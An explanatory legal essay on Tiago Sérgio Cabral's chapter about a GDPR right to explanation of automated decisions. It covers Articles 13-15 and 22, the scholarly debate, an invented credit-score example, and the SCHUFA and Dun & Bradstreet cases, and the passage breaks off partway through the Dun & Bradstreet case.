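# Tiago Sérgio Cabral's three legal bases for a right to explanation of AI decisions under the GDPR

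## The chapter and the dispute it entered

"AI and the Right to Explanation: Three Legal Bases under the GDPR" is a book chapter by Tiago Sérgio Cabral, a Portuguese lawyer who worked at the Lisbon law firm VdA when the chapter appeared. VdA describes its subject as whether people have a right to an explanation of AI-based decisions, and what the possible legal bases for that right are. For example, if a lender's software rejects an online loan application before any employee has looked at it, the question is whether European Union data protection law obliges the lender to explain why, and if so, which provision the applicant can cite.

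The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose personal data an organisation processes, in this case the loan applicant. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, in this case the lender. Data protection lawyers mostly use "legal basis" for the grounds in Article 6 that make processing lawful, such as consent. But in Cabral's title, as in the wider debate over explanations, it means the provision from which a right to explanation derives.

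No article of the GDPR is headed "right to explanation", so anyone who claims the right has to derive it from provisions on information, access and safeguards. Scholars have argued since 2016 about whether this derivation works. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, counts the right among the most important remedies individuals have for contesting AI, since holding an organisation to account arguably begins with understanding how its system works.

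The chapter is on pages 29 to 56 of *Data Protection and Privacy: Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence*, which Dara Hallinan, Ronald Leenes and Paul De Hert edited for Hart Publishing. The volume grew out of the thirteenth annual Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP), held in Brussels in January 2020. CPDP's *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 13* (2020) lists the publication date as 15 December 2020, but Cabral's CV lists 2021. Richard de la Tour (2024) also used 2021 when he cited the chapter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He was writing as an Advocate General, a member of the EU Court of Justice who gives a reasoned but non-binding opinion before the judges rule.

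Neither VdA's description nor the Advocate General's footnotes list the three legal bases of the title, so it is uncertain which provisions Cabral counted. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had tested three possible bases: the duties to notify in Articles 13 and 14, the right of access in Article 15, and Article 22 together with Recital 71. Cabral may have divided the law in the same way. It is safer to infer that Cabral thinks the right exists, because Richard de la Tour cites the chapter to support the statement that Article 15(1)(h) gives data subjects a genuine right to an explanation, though he doesn't cite a specific page.

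Cabral came to the subject as a practising lawyer. According to Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese site for researchers' CVs, Cabral took a law degree at the University of Minho in 2017 and a master's in EU law there in 2019, and was an associate at Vieira de Almeida (VdA) from 2018 to 2021. Two journal articles from 2020 cover similar questions about AI in other parts of EU law. "Forgetful AI" is about the right to erasure, under which people can have a controller delete their data. "Liability and artificial intelligence in the EU" is about whether the Product Liability Directive, the EU's rules on compensation for defective products, was adequate for AI. Kindylidi and Cabral (2021), in *Sustainability of AI*, use "artificial intelligence" for machine learning only, and give explainability as their first example of its inherent problems. That paper is about consumer law, so the chapter may define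 AI differently, but the definition does indicate the kind of system Cabral was writing about at the time.

Cabral has been a researcher at Minho since 2021 and practised at two further firms, the second in Brussels, until 2025. In September 2025 Cabral completed a doctorate at Minho and joined the European Commission as a legal and policy officer. The doctoral thesis is about where the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, help to interpret each other and where they may conflict.

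### What the GDPR provides

Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to notify the data subject. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the data subject, and the controller must provide the information at that moment. Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, as when a lender buys a file from a credit agency. Article 15 instead gives the data subject a right of access, which they exercise by asking and which lasts as long as the processing does.

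All three articles contain the same clause, at 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h). It requires the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling, of the kind that Article 22 covers. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their economic situation, health or performance at work. "At least in those cases", the controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the envisaged consequences of the processing for the data subject. The clause does not specify whether "the logic involved" means the logic of the lender's system or the logic of one refusal, and much of the later argument is about how to interpret that phrase.

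Article 22(1) gives data subjects the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated when no human has a meaningful part in it. In draft guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities took the view that token human oversight is not enough to take a decision outside the article.

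Article 22(2) makes three exceptions. A controller may take solely automated decisions where they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, where EU or national law authorises them, or where the data subject has given explicit consent. If the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to take suitable measures to protect the data subject, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. An authorising law must lay down suitable safeguards of its own.

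The list in Article 22(3) does not include an explanation. Recital 71 repeats the list and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. It guides the interpretation of the articles but is not binding by itself, so the refused applicant cannot simply invoke Recital 71 against the lender. The legal scholars Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, attribute most of the early conflict over the right to this difference between the recital and the article.

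### What would count as an explanation

People who disagree about the right to explanation often mean different things by it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, then researchers at the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, tried to sort out these meanings before analysing the law, and their categories have shaped the debate since.

Wachter and colleagues separate explanations first by content. A general explanation describes how a decision system works across all cases. It could include the system's specification, its decision trees, the criteria it applies and the classes into which it sorts people. A specific explanation describes why the system reached its result in one person's case. It could include the weight each feature carried, any rules the machine generated for that case, and information about the group the system compared the person with. They then separate explanations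 by whether the controller gives them before the decision (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*).

Their example is a credit scoring system. Before any decision, the provider can tell the applicant what types of data the system uses and what categories its decision tree contains. It can also explain that the purpose is to assign a credit score, and that lenders may use the score to set terms such as the interest rate. After the decision, the provider can also disclose the applicant's own score, the data used in that case and how the system weighted them.

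A specific explanation cannot normally come before the decision, because there is no result yet to explain. Wachter and colleagues allow for a partial exception where the model is simple and the provider has disclosed it in full. For example, a lender might publish a rule that applicants gain two points for each year in a job, lose five for each missed payment, and need at least ten to get a loan. An applicant with six years in a job and one missed payment could work out beforehand that they would score seven and be refused. Few people could do this for a system that relies on complex statistical methods, and even the provider may struggle to explain that system's decision afterwards.

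The difference in content matters more to the refused applicant than the difference in timing. A general explanation might reveal that the software uses income and payment history, but not whether the refusal came from a missed payment, a low salary or an error in the file. Without knowing that, the applicant would find it hard to decide whether a challenge is worth the trouble.

### The dispute in outline

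The phrase "right to explanation" entered the debate over the GDPR largely through a paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, presented at a machine learning workshop in 2016 and published in *AI Magazine* the following year. They claimed that the GDPR creates such a right but, according to Selbst and Powles, did not elaborate much beyond that. The claim still spread quickly. *Wired* reported in July 2016 that artificial intelligence was setting the internet up for a huge clash with Europe, and by early 2017 Wachter and colleagues could cite researchers, news outlets and government bodies that had taken the right to be part of the new law.

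Wachter and colleagues concluded that none of the three possible legal bases gives data subjects a right to a specific explanation of an automated decision after the controller has made it. On their reading, the GDPR provides only for a general explanation, which they call a limited "right to be informed". They added that even if a right to specific explanations did exist, it would cover few cases, because the decision would have to be solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. They warned that the regulation risked being "toothless" because it lacked precise language and explicit rights, and they proposed legislative steps to make automated decisions more transparent and controllers more accountable.

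Selbst and Powles replied later in 2017 in the same journal, *International Data Privacy Law*. They concluded that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not", and that the right should at least enable data subjects to exercise their other rights under the GDPR and human rights law. They thought that Wachter and colleagues had overreacted to Goodman and Flaxman, and that neither paper had dealt properly with the provisions on meaningful information about the logic involved, which best support the right.

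Part of this disagreement is about the word "explanation". As Selbst and Powles point out, the "right to be informed" that Wachter and colleagues accept is already a right to one type of explanation, so both sides agree that the lender owes the applicant some account of how its system works. They differ in substance over whether the lender must also explain the individual refusal. Wachter and colleagues say it need not. Selbst and Powles do not choose between general and specific explanations as fixed types, and would ask what the applicant needs to know in order to act. Their test could require a specific explanation in many cases, but not necessarily in all.

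Cabral's chapter therefore entered a dispute that had gone unresolved for several years. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, a note in a Berkeley law journal, traced the duty to give general explanations mainly to Articles 13 to 15, and reported that scholars still disagreed over whether data subjects could also obtain an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not rule on the point until 27 February 2025, in a case about a customer whom a mobile telephone operator had turned away because of an automated credit assessment. The court announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the data subject has a right to an explanation of how the decision about them was made.

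## Deriving an explanation from the rights to information and access

An applicant who relies on Articles 13 to 15 must first show that the refusal falls under Article 22. The clause on "the logic involved" refers to Article 22(1) and Article 22(4), which covers solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The words "at least in those cases" also allow disclosure in other cases, which European data protection authorities recommend as good practice.

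Article 13 requires a lender to provide the information at once, typically as the applicant fills in the form, while Article 14 gives a lender that has bought a credit file up to about a month. Article 15 has no such deadline, so an applicant refused in March can ask in April. The lender must answer even if its privacy notice already contained the same information.

The GDPR does not define "meaningful information about the logic involved". The closest thing to an official definition comes from the Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's data protection authorities until 2018. In its final guidelines of that year, the Working Party advised controllers to tell people which categories of data they use, why those data are relevant, how they build any profile and how they use it to reach a decision. Controllers need not disclose the full algorithm or explain its mathematics. In the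 guidelines' loan example, the lender tells the applicant that it uses information from the application form, past account conduct (including arrears) and public records of fraud or insolvency, and explains where this information came from and why it matters.

### An invented credit score

The following formula is invented, and much simpler than a real lender's would be:

score = 500 + 2 × months at current address − 60 × missed payments

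The lender approves anyone who scores 480 or more. An applicant with ten months at their address and one missed payment scores 500 + 20 − 60 = 460, so the lender refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, the same applicant would score 520 and pass.

In a general explanation, the lender might write that its software raises an applicant's score for a longer stay at their current address and lowers it for missed payments, and that the score determines whether the lender offers a loan. This is true for every applicant, but the refused applicant still wouldn't know how far their score fell short or whether the missed payment made the difference.

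In a specific explanation, the lender would give the applicant's score of 460 and the pass mark of 480. It would also say that ten months at the current address added 20 points and that the missed payment cost 60, without which the score would have been 520. If the missed payment is a bank's mistake, the applicant knows that correcting it would change the result. If it is genuine, they can work out that another ten months at the same address would bring the score to 480.

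The lender could also publish the formula and the pass mark. That would still be a general explanation, because every applicant would get the same text, but this applicant could use their own figures to calculate their score of 460. They would also see that the lender never refuses anyone with a clean payment record, since the score starts at 500. A general explanation can therefore be of little use to the applicant or very useful, depending on how complete it is.

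### The argument from timing and wording

Wachter and colleagues first argue that when notice under Article 13 falls due, there is no decision to explain yet. They call this the "timeline problem". In the invented example, the lender could describe its formula when the applicant opens the form, but it could not report a score of 460 before it knew about the ten months and the missed payment. This argument applies less clearly to Article 14, because a lender could buy a credit file, refuse the loan the next day and send its notice two weeks later, all within the time limit. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that Article 14 introduces some ambiguity, but do not think it changes the result.

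They also reject an attempt to read the notification duties together with the safeguards in Article 22(3), such as the right to contest a decision. The clause in Articles 13 and 14 refers to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, and neither contains those safeguards.

Article 15 is harder for them because the applicant can use it after the refusal, so they rely on its wording. Article 15(1)(h) repeats the clause from Articles 13 and 14, and they read all three as giving access to the same information. The phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. A credit agency can predict that its scores will affect interest rates, but in their view the phrase becomes incoherent if it applies to a decision already made. They find support in the German version, which they translate as "intended consequences", meaning what the controller wants to achieve by using the system. They also point out that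 Recital 71 refers to "an explanation of the decision reached", and that it would be odd for the legislators to have used different words in Article 15 if they had wanted it to provide the same thing.

*Legal framework*, a guide from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes a similar division. It lists the same three items under the right to be informed and the right of access, and cites Recital 71 for the explanation of a decision already made.

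Wachter and colleagues concede that they can't determine what Article 15 requires from its wording alone. They therefore turn to the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated processing. Most member states had limited this right to an account of how a system worked. In France and the UK, controllers had to name the factors they considered, but not the exact weight of each.

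German law had separate provisions entitling people to the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision and to the "logical structure" of the processing. The authors argue that Germany would not have needed both if access to the logic had already included the reasons. They also cite German judgments that allowed Schufa, a credit agency, to withhold its weightings and scoring formula. These judgments are weaker evidence, because the court found that humans had made the final decisions and so did not rule on what access to the logic required. In Austria, most decisions required only an account of how the system worked. But in one case the data protection commission indicated that people could also learn the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets, and so understand how a decision came about.

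The timing argument is convincing for Article 13 but doesn't apply to Article 15, and the argument from identical wording only partly makes up for this. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) raises the question of whether "logic" in Article 15 might require something different in substance, because people can invoke that article after the processing. The same words can require different information at different times. For example, a bank that must disclose "the balance of the account" will give one figure in March and another in April. Similarly, a lender that must disclose the logic involved has more to disclose once it has applied that logic to someone.

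### The argument from usefulness

Selbst and Powles start from the word "meaningful". The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training, and it should at least enable that person to exercise their rights. For example, the data subject should understand the decision well enough to tell whether they have a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles support this minimum with Article 5, which requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, and Article 12, which requires controllers to make it easier for people to exercise their rights.

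They also compare translations. The French and Dutch texts use words close to "useful" for "meaningful", while the German word is closer to "informative". They conclude that the test should be flexible. For instance, they would not require every controller to list the main factors behind a decision, because that might rule out complex systems that the controller could usefully explain in another way.

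The short general description in the invented example does badly by this standard. A list of factors without weights might help the applicant check their file for errors, but Selbst and Powles think such a list "is not much of an explanation". The applicant could not tell from the list whether correcting an error would make any difference.

Their second argument is that general and specific explanations are less separate than Wachter and colleagues suppose. A trained machine learning model is generally deterministic, so the same data always produce the same result, with no special rules for one person's case. A complete account of the system, combined with the person's data, therefore explains the individual result, as the published formula does for the applicant who scored 460.

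This also weakens the timing argument. The applicant has their own data, or can get them under Article 15, so they could work out the result before the lender announces it if they had a full enough account of the system. Wachter and colleagues accept this for simple models that the controller has fully disclosed. Selbst and Powles extend the point to most machine learning, although they note that this would probably require disclosing the whole model, which trade secrecy might prevent.

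The argument from determinism does not fully establish a right to explanation, because nobody in this dispute claims that the GDPR requires a complete account of the system. If the lender publishes only the short description, the applicant still lacks the full formula that would have explained the decision. When the account is partial, the case for a right to explanation depends on the first argument, that information too limited to act on is not meaningful.

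Selbst and Powles make this point using averages. If a lender tests its model and reports which factors matter most across all applicants, a typical applicant would learn a good deal, but an unusual one might learn nothing about why they were refused. Since each data subject holds the right individually, the same text could be enough for one person but not for another.

They regard the reading of Article 15 by Wachter and colleagues as circular. Wachter and colleagues read Articles 13 and 14 narrowly because of timing, so it makes little sense to apply the same reading to Article 15, where the timing problem does not arise. They also do not think the German and Austrian material is conclusive. It consists of non-binding interpretations of underused provisions in a law that the GDPR has replaced, and the GDPR added the requirement that the information be meaningful.

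Selbst and Powles leave open what "envisaged consequences" means. It could be a separate requirement that refers to the later effects of the processing, such as whether a loan applicant gets the loan and at what interest rate. Or it could qualify the words before it, so that the lender has to explain how its system treats that particular applicant. The second reading would require a tailored explanation every time, but their argument does not depend on it.

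Their reading of Article 15 seems to me stronger. It gives the word "meaningful" some effect and explains why someone might use the right after a refusal. They are less persuasive on Article 13, because a notice given when data is collected could explain a later refusal only if the lender disclosed nearly its whole model.

### When the model is opaque

In the invented formula, a missed payment always lowers the score by 60 points. If the lender replaced the formula with a neural network that used several hundred inputs, a missed payment might lower one applicant's score a lot and another's hardly at all, depending on the rest of their files. The lender could no longer give a single figure for it. Even if the lender published every number in the network and an expert used them to reproduce the refusal, the applicant would still not know the reason for it.

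Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, use researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity. A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because people lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or because it is too complex for anyone to understand. Publishing the invented formula would remove the secrecy, and a short lesson in the arithmetic would supply the technical knowledge. Neither would help much with a large neural network. Brkan and Bonnet, in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR’s Quest for Explanation*, call understanding the causes and correlations behind algorithmic decisions one of the major current challenges of computer science.

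How well a decision can be explained also depends on the type of model. Dirutigliano and Baldini quote the legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer, who points out that a finished decision tree allows a causal explanation of its results. With a neural network, even complete information about the system may not reveal a simple chain from input to output. Wischmeyer adds that people can still learn about such a network by testing hypotheses on it, as scientists do with other things they don't yet understand.

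The lender could run a test like this on a single refusal by removing the missed payment from the applicant's data and running the model again. If the applicant then passes, the lender could tell them that they would have got the loan without the missed payment. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell discuss in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It gives the applicant something they can use without explaining the whole network. But other changes, such as a smaller loan or a longer stay at the address, might also have reversed the refusal, and the lender chooses which one to mention.

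With an opaque model, it may be easier to explain one refusal in this limited way than to explain the whole system. This fits an objection by Selbst and Powles, who doubt that explaining a specific decision is always harder. They accept that many machine learning systems can't be explained, either as a whole or for individual decisions. But they argue that if the law requires something a technology can't provide, organisations have to change the technology or stop using it for these decisions.

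### Legibility and the official guidelines

Malgieri and Comandé (2017) address the problem of understanding more directly in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, published in the same issue of *International Data Privacy Law* as the reply by Selbst and Powles. They observe that the algorithms behind mortgage decisions and insurance prices are often both unknown and unintelligible to the people affected. With machine learning, even the controller may not understand them. Malgieri and Comandé call this a lack of "legibility".

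Disclosure would solve only the first of these problems. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) treats the article as a refinement of the right to explanation that builds on transparency. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri described legibility as making a decision-making system understandable to an individual who invokes their rights. This idea has a textual basis in Article 12(1), which requires controllers to provide information under Articles 13 to 15 in an "intelligible" form and in plain language. A lender that sent the refused applicant a file of network weights would fail this requirement, even if the file were complete.

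A requirement that information be intelligible does not by itself require an explanation of the individual decision. The short description of the invented score is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused this applicant. Requiring the lender to explain the refusal also takes something like the test of usefulness.

Both sides can quote the Working Party's 2018 guidelines. On Article 15(1)(h), the Working Party wrote that controllers should provide information about envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". It advised them to give general information on the factors in the decision and their weight "on an aggregate level". These passages support Wachter and colleagues. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* also notes that the guidelines mention the right to explanation only once, without detailing its scope or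 purpose, and omit it from their suggestions for good practice.

But the Working Party also wanted the information to be comprehensive enough for people "to understand the reasons for the decision". In its loan example, a lender that relies on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale to the applicant. It also said that even the general information under Article 15 should be useful for challenging the decision. These passages are much closer to Selbst and Powles's view.

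The invented score shows how hard it is to satisfy both sets of passages at once. If the lender disclosed only the weights, the applicant would know that one missed payment counts as much as thirty months at an address. They would not know the starting score or the pass mark, so they could not tell whether they would have passed without the missed payment. To find out, they would need either the rest of the formula or an explanation of their own case.

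The guidelines did not end the disagreement. Dirutigliano and Baldini leave the dispute over the GDPR aside, but they still describe Articles 13 to 15 as mainly giving rights to information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation.

The Advocate General's citation of the chapter shows that Cabral agrees with Selbst and Powles, at least on Article 15, but it does not give Cabral's reasoning. A lawyer could base that view on the usefulness of the information, on legibility, or on the fact that people can invoke Article 15 after a decision, and each basis could lead to a different view of how much the lender has to explain. It is also unclear whether Cabral thinks Articles 13 and 14 support the right.

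## Deriving an explanation from the safeguards on automated decisions

The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply after a controller has made a decision, so this route avoids the timing problem that weakens the argument from Article 13. Its difficulty is that the article lists three safeguards and does not include an explanation among them.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) restricts solely automated decisions, but lawyers disagree about whether it prohibits them or only gives people a right to object. A prohibition would protect people automatically, so a lender whose software refuses loans without human involvement would break the law unless an exception applied, even if no applicant complained. Under a right to object, the lender could carry on until someone objected. Wachter and colleagues think the wording allows both readings. Alessandra Silveira, a legal scholar at the University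 of Minho, where Cabral studied, describes the restriction in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2023) as "apparently" a general prohibition.

Besides refusals of credit and jobs, the Working Party's examples of decisions with "similarly significant" effects include university admissions, as Silveira reports.

To use an exception in Article 22(2), a lender might argue that it needs automated decisions to enter into loan contracts, or it might ask applicants for explicit consent. A benefits office is more likely to rely on a national law that authorises it to decide claims by software.

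Under the safeguards in Article 22(3), a refused applicant could ask an employee to review the application, explain that the missed payment on file is a bank's mistake, and demand a different result. Silveira adds that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to understand the automated result and change it. The 1995 directive mentioned only one safeguard, the chance to put one's point of view. The GDPR added human intervention and the right to contest, so older national practice gives little guidance on what contesting a decision requires.

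### From contesting to explaining

The argument for an explanation starts from the right to contest. An applicant who knows only that the lender refused them can demand a review but cannot say what was wrong with the decision. In the invented example, the applicant with a score of 460 would have no reason to dispute the missed payment if they did not know it was why the lender refused the loan.

Article 22(3) requires the controller to take "suitable measures" to protect the data subject, including "at least" the three named rights, so other measures may also be necessary. Recital 71 gives an example by listing an explanation alongside those rights. On this argument, the recital helps define a duty that the article already imposes, rather than creating one itself.

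If the derivation works, it supports an explanation of the specific decision, because the recital refers to an explanation of "the decision reached". Wachter and colleagues agree that the recital would require such an explanation if it were binding.

The right to contest a decision plausibly implies a right to an explanation, but does not strictly entail one. An applicant can contest a refusal without knowing the reasons and leave the reviewer, who must then understand the system, to find the mistake. But such a challenge depends entirely on the reviewer's diligence, and the applicant's right to state a point of view is of little use if they do not know which facts mattered. The derivation therefore assumes that the right to contest must be useful to the person who holds it. Selbst and Powles make the same assumption about "meaningful information".

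### The drafting history

Wachter and colleagues reply that the minimum requirements in Article 22(3) are unambiguous. A controller that meets them complies with the law, so the recital has nothing to clarify. They also cite earlier drafts to argue that legislators deliberately left the explanation out of the article.

The European Commission's original 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. In 2013 a European Parliament report proposed adding one to the article itself, as part of "the right to obtain human assessment and an explanation of the decision". In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the explanation out of the article and suggested adding it to the recital. The final 2016 text followed the Council's approach. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the legislators intentionally made the right non-binding.

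Parliament asked for Article 22 to require an explanation in every case and did not get it, which is strong evidence against reading the article that way. It is weaker evidence that the article never requires one, because negotiators who rejected the idea altogether could have deleted it from the recital as well. The Council's draft also introduced the three rights with "such as", while the final text uses "at least", which makes those rights compulsory but still allows other safeguards. An explanation could therefore be necessary where the other safeguards would not protect the person without it.

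Wachter and colleagues accept that courts could later interpret "suitable measures" to include an explanation, either generally or case by case, though they call this "only one possible future".

The drafts also reveal a problem in the recital's wording for supporters of the right. Recital 71 refers to an explanation of the decision reached "after such assessment". In Parliament's version, "such assessment" meant the human assessment mentioned just before it. The final recital refers to "human intervention" instead, but keeps "such assessment". If the phrase kept its original meaning, the lender would have to explain the decision its employee reached on review, not the software's original refusal. The applicant would get that explanation too late to use it in the review, although it could still help them decide whether to go to court. Wachter and colleagues take the recital to mean the automated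 decision itself, which fits better with a safeguard against automation.

### What a recital can do

Wachter and colleagues rely on *Casa Fleischhandel*, a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may cast light on the interpretation of a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Silveira instead cites the same paragraph as authority that recitals are powerful tools for clarifying binding provisions, and the court's sentence fairly supports both uses.

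Silveira also cites *Nilsson*, a 1998 judgment, for the rule that nobody can use a recital to depart from the provisions of the law it introduces. Silveira reads two later judgments, *Lindqvist* (2003) and *C* (2007), as authority that recitals have legal force and clarify the scope and purpose of legislation. Silveira goes further here than Roberto Baratta, a legal scholar whom Wachter and colleagues quote. Baratta accepts that recitals can resolve ambiguities but denies that they have any legal effect of their own.

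Under *Casa Fleischhandel*, the applicant cannot rely on Recital 71 alone. Article 22(3) requires "at least" the three safeguards it names, so an explanation can be added without contradicting the text. If the list were exhaustive, an explanation would contradict the article, and *Nilsson* would be a further obstacle.

The article's duty to take "suitable measures" leaves much open, so Recital 71 has something to clarify. Wachter and colleagues find the three listed rights clear, but the list comes after this broader duty. A court could use the recital to decide which measures are suitable without treating the recital itself as a rule. The case law therefore permits a court to derive a right to explanation this way, but does not oblige it to.

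Wachter and colleagues also argue from legal certainty. Authorities can fine controllers for breaching their duties, and fining a lender for breaching a duty that nobody had clearly laid down would conflict with fair trial and the rule of law. This is a good reason for caution about fines, but it has less force when an applicant only asks a court to order the lender to give reasons, because the lender is not then punished for misreading the law.

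### Decisions that a law authorises

Silveira cites Cabral's chapter on a narrower point, the safeguards for decisions authorised by law. Article 22(3) does not mention these decisions. If a national law lets a benefits office use software to reject claims, Article 22(2)(b) requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them. Silveira sees no compelling reason to exempt such decisions from the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision, and relies on Cabral for support.

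The footnote gives no page and does not describe Cabral's reasoning. The arguments in the surrounding text are Silveira's own. Silveira argues that leaving these people without safeguards would be hard to reconcile with the right to data protection in Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and that Recital 71 calls for suitable safeguards "in any case". Silveira also argues that the purpose of Article 22 can only be to prevent decisions without an individual assessment by a human being. The list of judgments on recitals in the same footnote is Silveira's separate addition.

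The argument from "in any case" is good, because in the recital those words follow a list of all three exceptions, including authorisation by law. But stretching Article 22(3) to cover an exception it omits would come close to what *Nilsson* forbids. Using the recital to interpret "suitable measures" in Article 22(2)(b), which already applies to authorising laws, would be safer. An explanation would still be one of those measures, since Recital 71 has a single list of safeguards for all three exceptions. A benefits claimant would then have as strong a case for an explanation as a loan applicant.

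Silveira's citation indicates that Cabral's chapter discusses the safeguards in Article 22, which makes it more likely that Article 22 is one of the three legal bases in the chapter's title. The citation does not show that Cabral derives an explanation from those safeguards.

### Human involvement and the SCHUFA judgment

This route is unavailable when a human has a real part in the decision. If a loan officer reads the file, phones the applicant's employer and then refuses the loan, the decision is not solely automated, so the applicant has no safeguards under Article 22, even if the software's recommendation was the deciding factor. Parliament's 2013 draft also restricted decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text kept only "solely".

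Silveira writes that human oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer can consider all the relevant data and change the outcome. If a lender has a person genuinely review every application, the Article 22 safeguards do not apply, and neither does any right to explanation derived from them. Its applicants get the human judgment that Article 22 is meant to secure, but they may not learn why they were refused.

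A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another makes the final decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, and the bank refused the loan. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the logic involved and for the erasure of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the specific data it had used and the importance of each item, saying its method was a trade secret.

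The German court hearing OQ's case asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22. If it was not, SCHUFA could say that only the bank had made a decision, while the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. In March 2023 Advocate General Priit Pikamäe advised that the score was a decision if the bank, "in accordance with consistent practice", drew strongly on it.

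The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. This extended Article 22 to companies that never handle the loan application. The credit agency must now justify its scoring under one of the article's exceptions, and the applicant can ask the agency how it calculated the score.

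The new test is not easy to apply. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on the score, but a bank that weighs it against salary and savings may not. The Advocate General left such questions of fact to national courts. Silveira, writing before the judgment, expected judges to find them difficult and warned that the words "draws strongly" could undermine the judgment's impact. Silveira argued that people need protection from the inferences in a profile whether or not an automated decision follows.

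The judgment also makes the point about authorised decisions matter more in practice. A credit agency often has no contract with the person it scores. Silveira explains that if the score is a decision, national law must authorise the agency's activity, which is the exception that Article 22(3) omits. A person scored under such a law would therefore depend on that law's safeguards, unless the GDPR requires the same safeguards as for decisions based on contract or consent.

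### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It wanted the law to state that controllers may take solely automated decisions under certain conditions. It also wanted to clarify the contract exception, so that a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it.

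AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from the general ban on automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also criticised a shift away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The member states seemed to share some of this concern. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, the Council appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure from its first compromise text.

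By June the Council was considering a more limited change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from its presidency, lists the main proposed changes to the GDPR, none of them to Article 22. But a draft recital in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) appears to keep the Commission's clarification about contracts. The recital also says that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

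If that arrangement survives, lenders would have to rely on a recital to interpret "necessary", much as applicants rely on Recital 71 to interpret "suitable measures". The limits in *Casa Fleischhandel* and *Nilsson* would apply to both interpretations. A broader contract exception would let lenders automate more refusals, but the safeguards in Article 22(3) would apply to each one. Applicants would have less protection from automated decisions but, if the derivation is sound, a right to an explanation of more of them.

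The Council did not adopt the June draft. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that a group of member states led by Germany asked for more time. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's summary of that position, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the June wording on contracts survived. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions can begin negotiating. The 2016 text of Article 22 remains in force until they agree on an amendment.

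## What the Court of Justice decided, and what it left open

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), according to which CK was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it, and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 the court found that CK could not tell from this how D&B had arrived at her score. It held that D&B had breached Article 15(1)(h), at least by not properly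 justifying its refusal to disclose more.

That decision became final, but D&B gave CK nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered that D&B had done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to decide exactly what D&B had to give her. The court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, D&B would also have to supply other people's results under the same formula. Richard de la Tour puts the number of comparable cases at 25 or more.

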